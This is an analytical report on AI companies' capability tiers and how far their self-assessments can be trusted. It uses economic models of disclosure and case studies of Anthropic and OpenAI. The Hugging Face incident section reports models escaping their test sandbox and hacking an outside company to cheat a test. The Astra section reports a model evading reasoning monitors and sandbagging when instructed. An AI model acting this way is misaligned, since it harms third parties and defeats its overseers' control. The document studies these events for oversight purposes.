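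These figures are compatible with the system card because the index measures the share of work that AI does, while the threshold concerns the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude made 90% of the work three times as fast, research would go 2.5 times as fast. The index is consistent with either speedup, so it can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

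METR came closer to an answer in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

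If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is more than a doubling. The baseline also matters, because METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Someone who considers a speedup of 1.7 dramatic could agree with her without disputing any of Anthropic's data.

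Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

Employees' own estimates were much more dramatic. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. That scepticism is reasonable, but it should apply equally to employees' impressions that a model is not dangerous. After an earlier survey on Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*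 called on Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering, and to admit if it did not take the results seriously.

### Do the published reports support the tiers?

In June 2025, the watchdog site AI Lab Watch reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its main complaint is that the companies publish strong capability results and then call the model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. The site also accuses them of under-elicitation, and of withholding the details an outsider would need to judge how serious the problem is.

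OpenAI, for example, said its o3 model was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, so it placed the model below its High tier. Yet o3 had nearly saturated one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and it matched or clearly beat experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion, according to *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*. The same post criticises Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, because Anthropic seemed not to have drawn out the model's full ability on at least one test.

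*Audit Cards* (2025) also found that most evaluation reports left out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, and recommends more openness where reporting is still limited. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 answers some of these complaints, at least in biology, by including the cutoffs, human scores for comparison where they exist, and reasons for discounting strong results. The criticism still applies to its reporting on AI research, where Anthropic keeps most of its internal measures private.

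Companies can reply that a poorly supported tier may still be correct. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but rejected the argument for it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought Anthropic had put the model in the right tier, but warned that the company's process was breaking down and might not get the next model right. But a correct tier doesn't help outsiders much if they can confirm it only later, from someone else's tests or months of public use.

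Some evidence is also risky to publish. McCandlish defended heavy cuts to METR's November report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, and the same reasoning applies to detailed results about pathogens. But according to Infobae, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

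A different reply is that some thresholds are so cautious that they exaggerate the danger. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test where experts average 0.221, but answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Anthropic describes its RNA design task as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". It also designs its automated tests to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible, which even experienced researchers struggle to do in real work. A company that raises a tier because of such scores may well set it too high.

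This is a fair point about individual tests, though Anthropic also warns that the same tests may miss how much a model helps by making biological research more productive in general. A more direct approach is to measure what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Mythos Preview, in which virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne. Anthropic did not run one for Opus 5.

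## When does an honest self-assessment pay?

A company has a financial reason to be honest about its model when honesty costs less than either finding a dangerous ability and hiding it or avoiding finding it. Economists worked out most of the theory decades ago for polluters, careless drivers and makers of consumer products, and it applies to capability tiers with a few changes.

### Hiding a known result

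Suppose a company has tested its model and knows that the model belongs in the high tier. Let C be the cost of that tier, including the extra security, the delay and the lost sales. Let S be the value of any help the company gets for declaring the tier, such as government assistance with security. An honest declaration then costs the company C − S.

If the company puts the model in a lower tier instead, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out. The chance of that is the detection probability, p. Let F be everything the company loses in that case, from fines to customers. Hiding the result costs pF on average, so a company that cares only about money will declare the high tier when

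C − S ≤ pF.

Suppose C is $500 million. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay to a $10 billion product line cost between $80 million and $800 million. With no help and a one-in-three chance of detection, F must be at least $1.5 billion.

This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. A larger penalty can then make up for a lower chance of punishment, and vice versa. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 5,000 deters a company as much as a one-in-three chance of losing 1,500. Becker adds that people with judicial experience generally think the likelihood of punishment matters more than its size, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

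If a larger fine could always make up for a lower chance of investigation, a regulator could save money by investigating rarely and imposing enormous fines. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, repeat this argument but cap the fine at what the offender owns. If a company owns only 1,000, a larger fine adds no deterrence, and p has to rise to one half. Shavell had analysed this limit in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem": firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A leading AI company could probably pay a fine of 1,500. It might not be able to pay for a catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes, so the prospect of paying compensation deters it less than it would deter a company that could pay in full.

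Kaplow and Shavell mainly study people who report their own violations. In their model, a violator who confesses pays a reduced penalty r, while one who stays quiet faces the full penalty s with probability p. The violator confesses if r ≤ ps, which has the same form as the condition for tiers. If p is one third, the state has to take at least two thirds off the penalty to get a confession. The state also gains because it doesn't have to investigate anyone who confesses. They observe that, in practice, the reduction is often modest even when violators have a good chance of escaping punishment.

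A regulator can't simply copy this scheme for tiers. It can reduce a fine without making anyone less safe, but part of C pays for safeguards, and waiving those would defeat the purpose of the tier. Help with the cost has to replace the reduced fine.

Investigators also make mistakes, which Kaplow and Shavell include in an extension of their model. For tiers, p is the chance that someone investigates multiplied by the chance that the investigation reaches the right answer. If a regulator examines half of all models and recognises two thirds of the high-tier ones it examines, p is one third. The regulator may also fine an honest company by mistake. Suppose a company that correctly places its model in the low tier faces a 10% chance of this. If the fine is 1,500, its expected loss is 150, so it keeps the low tier rather than pay 500 for the high one. If the fine is 6,000, the expected loss is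 600 and the company would do better to choose the high tier, so very large fines require accurate investigators.

### Choosing not to know

A company doesn't start out knowing the answer. Before testing, it knows only that there is some chance, π, that its model belongs in the high tier. Suppose a test costs t and always gives the right answer. The detection probability and the loss may depend on what the company did, so let p₁ and F₁ apply if it tested and hid the result, and p₂ and F₂ if it never tested. Suppose also that it faces these losses only if the model really is high-tier. Its expected costs are then:

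- **Test and tell:** t + π(C − S)
- **Test and hide:** t + πp₁F₁
- **Do not test:** πp₂F₂

With C = 500, t = 10 and π = 0.3, the costs in millions of dollars are:

| Fine and help | Test and tell | Test and hide | Do not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1, detection certain, no help | 160 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Fine of 1,500, detection one in three, no help | 160 | 160 | 150 |
| Fine of 1,500, detection one in three, help worth 300 | 70 | 160 | 150 |
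| As above, but no penalty for an untested model | 70 | 160 | 0 |

A fine of 1 is never enough to make telling the cheapest choice, even if the regulator catches every offender. Adding help worth 300 to that fine doesn't change the company's choice, because telling would still cost 70, while not testing would cost 0.3. A fine of 1,500 makes telling and hiding equally expensive, but the company can save 10 by not testing. Combining the 1,500 fine with the help makes telling the cheapest choice by a wide margin.

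Preventing strategic ignorance therefore takes more than preventing lies. Testing and telling must cost no more than not testing, so t + π(C − S) ≤ πp₂F₂. Dividing both sides by π gives

p₂F₂ ≥ C − S + t/π.

The expected penalty for releasing an untested high-tier model has to be at least the net cost of the tier plus t/π, where t is the cost of the test and π is the chance that it finds a dangerous result. In the example without help, t/π is about 33, so the expected penalty has to be about 533. If the chance of detection is one in three, the fine has to be 1,600. The required fine rises quickly as a dangerous result becomes less likely. If π is only 0.01, t/π is 1,000 and the fine has to be 4,500.

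If nobody punishes ignorance, the left side is zero, and not testing costs a company less than testing and reporting the result honestly, unless the help exceeds C + t/π, or about 533. But with that much help, a company would receive more for declaring the high tier than the tier costs, so it could profit by declaring it for every model without testing any.

Declaring the high tier without a conclusive test can also make sense when the tier adds little cost. The company pays C − S for certain but saves the cost of testing, t. This is cheaper than testing and telling if C − S is less than t/(1 − π), which is about 14 in the example. A precautionary classification is therefore most attractive to a company that has already built the safeguards, as Anthropic had when it treated Opus 5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold.

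The table uses the same fine and detection probability for hiding and for not testing, except in its last row. But a company that hides a result leaves records and witnesses, and a court will probably treat it more harshly than one that never knew. Suppose a regulator catches half the companies that hide a result and fines them 2,000, but catches only a fifth of those that release an untested high-tier model and fines them 500. Without help, telling costs 160, hiding 310 and not testing 30. Because not testing is cheapest, companies would skip the tests, and the regulator would find few hidden results.

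Jennifer Arlen identified a similar trap in her 1994 work on corporate crime. When a company looks for wrongdoing by its employees, prosecutors become more likely to punish the company for what it finds, so a harsher penalty can lead it to look less. In 1997, she and Reinier Kraakman argued for reducing the penalty when a company monitors itself and reports what it finds. Some governments run schemes that reward reporting. Angelucci and Han note that these schemes reduce the company's penalty and often protect the employees involved.

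### Weak tests and duties to test

The leading AI companies do test their models, if only because they need to know what they are selling. If they practice strategic ignorance, they are more likely to under-elicit their models' capabilities than to skip testing. The same calculation shows when a company has a reason to try harder to elicit them.

Suppose extra elicitation raises by 10 percentage points the chance that testers recognise a high-tier model. Apart from the price of the work, this changes the company's expected cost by 0.3 × 0.1 × (C − S − p₂F₂), where p₂F₂ is now the expected penalty for a high-tier model that the tests missed. What the company should spend depends on the help and the penalty:

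- With no help and an expected penalty of 500, the change is zero, so the company has no financial reason to spend anything on extra elicitation.
- With help worth 300 and the same penalty, extra elicitation saves the company 9, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount.
- With the same help but a regulator that excuses every missed danger as an honest mistake, better elicitation costs the company 6 on top of the price of the work.

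A regulator could instead fine a company for failing to test, whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. The expected fine for not testing is then p₂F₂ rather than πp₂F₂. Without help, testing and telling costs 160, so at a one-in-three chance of detection a fine of 480 is enough, compared with 1,600 if only companies with dangerous models are fined. The regulator may also find it easier to check whether a company ran a test than to establish what its model can do. It would still have to punish companies for hiding results, or a company could run the test and ignore the result.

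In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) agree that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require companies to disclose what they learn. But regulators know too little to regulate testing well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not for longer. A rule that AI companies must test for virology skills would leave a similar gap unless it also specified the tools, the number of attempts and the version of the model. Even then, a company could run only the tests the rule required.

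### Why silence need not reveal bad news

Customers might be expected to assume the worst about any company that withholds its results, leaving less for a regulator to do. Under some conditions, this suspicion should force every company to disclose.

Suppose four products cause their buyers an average of $0, $10, $20 and $30 of harm. Each company knows its own figure, can prove it, and can't lie about it. Buyers know all this but don't know which product has which figure. If every company stays silent, buyers assume the average of $15. The companies at $0 and $10 then disclose, because buyers think their products are worse than they are. Buyers conclude that the remaining two average $25, so the company at $20 discloses too. That leaves only the company at $30, and buyers can infer its figure even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom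 each published versions of the argument in 1981.

The argument fails if some companies have not run a test and buyers can't tell which ones. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) traces models of markets in which only some sellers have information to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye.

Suppose half of a large number of companies have tested their products and half have not, with the same four levels of harm equally common in both groups. Companies that find $0 or $10 disclose. The silent group then contains all the untested products, which average $15, and the tested ones at $20 and $30. Since untested products outnumber tested ones in this group two to one, the group averages about $18.30. A company that finds $20 therefore does better by keeping quiet and passing for one that never tested.

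A law that requires companies to disclose their results would end this, but it also makes testing less worthwhile. Suppose each dollar of harm that buyers expect costs the company a dollar of profit:

- **Without the law:** Buyers assume $18.30 of harm from an untested product. If a company tests, it can disclose a good result and hide a bad one, so buyers assume $11.70 on average. The test is worth about $6.70 per unit sold.
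- **With the law:** Buyers believe a silent company when it says it has no results, so they assume $15. If it tests, it must disclose whatever it finds, and the average is still $15. The test is worth nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that, in their model, a test is always worth less to a company under a disclosure law than when the company may stay silent. The test keeps some value because the company can adjust its price to what it learns, but fewer companies test, and society can end up better or worse off. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a more extreme version of the paradox, in which a seller will test and disclose unless the law makes disclosure compulsory. Buyers can believe a seller that says it has no results when the law requires disclosure, but when disclosure is voluntary they will suspect it of hiding them.

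*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) gives a reason to worry less about the lost tests. It finds that sellers who may keep quiet have too much incentive to acquire information, and that society benefits from requiring them to disclose it. Some information only lets a seller learn something early and adds nothing to the value of the goods, so society loses little if nobody pays for it. This objection is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because they cost little compared with the harm they might help prevent, and a company that learns of a danger can act on it.

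AI differs from these economic models in two ways that make silence safer for the company. In the models, a product's risks fall on its buyers, who will pay less for a dangerous one. But if someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, most of the victims will not be the company's customers, and a customer who wants help with programming has little reason to pay less. The second difference is that outsiders often can't tell how hard a company tried to elicit dangerous capabilities, even when its system card reports a test. A company that made little effort can therefore look the same as one that tested thoroughly and found nothing.

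*Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model did not reach a threshold is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't distinguish a model far below the threshold from one just under it. Outside certifiers may not want full openness either. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, a certifier that maximises its profit leaves some sellers uninformed, so informed sellers can still pass as uninformed.

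Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this avoids much of the disclosure problem. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk. The company does need to know it, because it will pay for any harm and has to set its price accordingly. This doesn't work if the company can't afford to pay, which is the problem Shavell described in 1986.

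### Recent models of AI developers

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derive an inequality similar to the first one for AI agents that report to one another. An agent gains V if another agent accepts its rule-breaking proposal, and loses L if an audit detects its false report. If we ignore the cost of writing the reports, lying brings no expected gain when p(V + L) ≥ V. An agent that is caught loses L and also misses out on V, because the other agent rejects the proposal.

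The same could happen to an AI company if the regulator makes it adopt the high tier after all. Its total loss F of 1,500 would then include the 500 it had tried to avoid, so a fine of 1,000 would be enough. This assumes the regulator acts early, because a company that has already sold the model for a year without the safeguards keeps most of what it gained.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4.1 played a trader and a risk manager. The risk manager approved few bad proposals at any level of auditing, which the researchers attributed largely to requiring claims that it could check. This supports asking AI companies for specific claims about their tests, although a language model playing a trader is weak evidence of how a company would behave.

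*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep developers that break its requirements out of the market without driving away those that meet them. In one version, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and can then earn an amount that depends on its test results. This works if developers that break the requirements expect to earn no more than the fee, while those that meet them expect to profit. In another version, developers pay penalties instead, and the expected penalty for breaking the requirements must be at least as large as a credit tied to the fee.

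They prove that such a rule exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. (The full condition is that the failing set is closed and convex.) A checklist often violates this condition. Suppose a model qualifies for the lower tier if it scores below 50 on both a biology test and a hacking test. One model scores 80 in biology and 10 in hacking, and another scores 10 and 80, so both fail. A company that sends half of all requests to each model averages 45 on both tests and passes, even though its customers can reach two dangerous models. The regulator would have to test the models separately or set stricter limits that also exclude some safe ones.

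In this basic model, developers know whether they meet the requirements, so the model applies better to a company that wants to hide a known danger than to one that would rather not look for dangers.

Models like these include only a few actors. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the mathematics becomes unmanageable as more kinds of actors respond to one another, so they simulate a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. Keeping test questions secret from developers brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer this as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction. The simulated developers also aim for high scores, whereas a real company may prefer a low score if a high one would put its model in an expensive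 tier.

### What the inequality leaves out

The people who run an AI company may refuse to lie even when lying would be profitable. They probably have fewer qualms about not looking for a result than about hiding one, since not looking doesn't require anyone to say anything false. A company full of honest people may therefore be more prone to strategic ignorance than to fraud.

Employees can also put pressure on the company by objecting, resigning or warning outsiders, which makes it riskier to hide a result that many of them have seen. But employees who own shares may want the launch as much as the executives do. A manager's interests can also differ from the company's, since the manager may benefit from a launch this year and leave before the company pays the fine. Even the company gives less weight to a distant penalty. At an interest rate of 10% a year, 1,500 payable in five years is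 worth about 930 today. A one-in-three chance of losing it is worth about 310, well below the 500 needed to make honesty pay.

Self-deception changes the numbers the company puts into the calculation. If staff who want to launch persuade themselves that π is 0.05 instead of 0.3, t/π rises from 33 to 200, and the fine needed to make them test rises from 1,600 to 2,100. They may also underestimate the chance of detection, which Kaplow and Shavell list among the reasons people fail to report violations. Other violators don't know they have broken a rule, such as a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A fine can't make a company report a violation it doesn't know about, but it can give the company a reason to check.

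A company may also hurt itself by setting the tier too low. Thieves might steal weights it protected too weakly, or a disaster might destroy its business. Let D be the loss it expects from treating a high-tier model as a low-tier one, even if no regulator finds out. The condition for testing becomes p₂F₂ + D ≥ C − S + t/π, and if D is 100, the necessary fine falls from 1,600 to 1,300. But a company can protect itself dishonestly by guarding its weights as though the model were in the high tier while declaring the lower tier and selling to everyone, which leaves the public exposed to misuse.

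C also depends on what rivals do, although the inequality has C fixed. Suppose declaring a high-tier model costs a company 400 if its rivals are honest about theirs and 700 if they are not. If the expected penalty for hiding is 500, each company will declare a high-tier model when it expects the others to do so and hide it when it expects them to hide theirs, so the same penalty can result in either an honest industry or a dishonest one.

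## What have AI companies done when a tier was about to bind?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were more willing to call a model dangerous than to accept a duty they had not prepared for. Both placed models in higher tiers before they were sure the models belonged there, but both also narrowed, reinterpreted or rewrote requirements that they would have struggled to meet.

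### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the safeguards it requires once a model passes a certain threshold. The company was still working out whether Opus 4 had passed it. Anthropic said that testing capabilities was "inherently challenging" and took longer as models approached higher thresholds (Williams, Dreksler et al., *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

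The protections included a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Shortly before the release, in a policy update dated 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer has to guard against employees who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still has to guard against employees with no access to those systems, but the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal a model.

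AI Lab Watch calls this exception dubious. The exception probably covers many people, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic added the exception because it now had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. That is an inference from the timing, though a reasonable one.

Anthropic left out the most sophisticated state programmes because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to what they can already do. That reasoning is plausible for a state with its own weapons programme, but less so for an insider, who could pass the weights to someone with far fewer resources. In Anthropic's defence, the main danger at this level comes from terrorists and other small groups, and few of them could recruit an employee with the right access.

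OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for its users. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, making it the first OpenAI product in that tier. In April, OpenAI had placed its o3 model below High. OpenAI later said that in June it had set out the safeguards, expert work and security controls it was preparing as its models neared the High threshold in biology.

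One of the new safeguards was a pair of monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations on a sensitive topic, and a second model checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI has kept its later models in the same tier with similar protections, so it paid most of the cost of building them only once.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests, one for each skill that serious attacks have required in the past: finding exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. A High model must pass all three, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is High.

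The new model was far ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on only one of three tests. In full attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. The two models did equally well at finding and exploiting flaws in competition puzzles, and on the test of consistency the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI says a lack of consistency had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, so if the consistency test decided the matter, the new model was rated High because of a gain of three percentage points.

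The security firm Irregular got more mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 86% of its simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2-thinking, a model related to GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 100% with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to keep the model below High, but it didn't.

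However, OpenAI already had the safeguards against misuse. It says they took months of work, and outside specialists had been attacking them since December, using earlier models. The tier also put few restrictions on most customers. Anyone who logged in could use the advanced cyber functions by default, although OpenAI monitored this use and made frequent users verify their identity.

The safeguards also didn't have to be very strong. In 1,375 hours, the specialists found six jailbreaks that worked on every test request, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk low enough, reasoning that jailbreaks would be hard to find and that its monitoring could catch people who used them.

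### "In conjunction with"

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. A model that is good at hacking might get around its developer's controls. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The claim matters legally because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

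OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions. It concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

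The dispute is partly about a table in the framework that describes each tier's risks in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. OpenAI uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the risks column, where it qualifies one way the harm might come about. The safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Another table in the framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. For models that are already High or Critical, it lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy. This suggests that OpenAI did connect the two when it wrote the framework. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but the Midas Project's reading is closer to what the safeguards column requires.

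OpenAI also asked for different amounts of proof about hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a robust test for that ability, relying on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a public test of work at a computer's command line. OpenAI had built the safeguards that the cautious assumption about hacking called for, but not all of those that a cautious assumption about autonomy would have required. By its own account, its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report.

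OpenAI's first framework treated autonomy as one of the dangers to track. Version 2, from April 2025, moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Ten months later, OpenAI had to judge this ability to decide whether a safeguard applied, but it had set no threshold for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed in the High tier, and the other was a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

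*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought OpenAI now had a Critical model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Calvin thought the research model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

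Johnston also gave a reason to doubt that the model had reached Critical. One way to reach that tier is to build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. But a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal, and that part of the definition doesn't mention severity. To apply it, OpenAI would have had to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel.

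OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the tier. On 28 July it promised to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, under the framework, once it had finished investigating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the incident and its causes but doesn't assign the research model a tier. Six days later, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it can't have already given the research model that designation. OpenAI appears not to have explained why publicly.

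By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the saved copies into restricted storage. A Critical rating would have required little more after that. It would have mattered more in the weeks before, because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it wasn't monitoring their reasoning during these tests. By declaring the research model Critical, OpenAI would have admitted developing it without the protections its framework calls for.

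OpenAI also had earlier signs of what its research models could do. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent, a copy of a model working on a task, get internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So that analysis couldn't settle whether OpenAI should have reconsidered the model's tier in May or June.

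The incident also revived the February dispute. The research model had worked alone for a long time, and Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. OpenAI's findings suggest these safeguards would have helped. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. But the framework may not have required the safeguards for this model. It requires them when internal use is large-scale, and OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model.

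### Astra

OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on 19 July, another model in the same family separately gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. That model's final training differed from Astra's, and it relied on keys and code that other agents had left behind, so the episode shows less skill than the original attack. It still gave OpenAI a reason to look closely at Astra almost three weeks before its first announcement.

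OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, that it couldn't rule out Critical, and it told the public the next day. Its safeguards weren't ready. The framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but left OpenAI to define that standard later, as AI Lab Watch had pointed out. OpenAI therefore had to work out what the tier required while deciding whether the model belonged there.

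In practice, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls, while some training and testing continued. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring continues to add roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

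OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical and six days before it released the model. By then it had better test results. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in one set of cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

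Some weaknesses remained at release. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra is generally less obedient than Sol. But a low score is weaker evidence if a model can fake one undetected, so it will be harder to be confident that future models belong in a low tier.

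The two-week pause is evidence of caution, but the tier was only part of the reason for it. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. In August, however, it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements could be true, because the incident and the test results came within weeks of each other.

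OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Experts were already saying in public that it had a Critical model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had also said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test Astra. A company that expects others to examine its model has less to gain from assigning it a low tier, whether or not the company is cautious.

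Later in August, OpenAI faced questions about the staff who do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Rewriting the commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, does not require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others continue without them, the world may end up less safe.

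This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company gives customers and influence to less careful ones. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it published its first policy and its models were far from the thresholds. By February 2026, its automated tests could no longer give much assurance that its models were below the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which concerned replacing an entry-level researcher. The higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, called for security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers, and AI Lab Watch had doubted that Anthropic would have it by 2027. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise when keeping it had become more likely to hurt its business, but competition had changed as well, so the timing doesn't establish the motive.

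OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, while it was applying the highest tier for the first time. It told Axios and other reporters that it was tightening its standards as models became more capable. Most of the changes it has described are stricter, such as monitoring more of its training and asking for evidence of good behaviour earlier. By November, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

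However, a rewrite can tighten some rules and loosen others. OpenAI promised in February to write its narrower reading of "in conjunction with" into future versions. If it does, the Midas Project won't be able to make the same complaint about the next model, even if OpenAI treats that model the same way it treated GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

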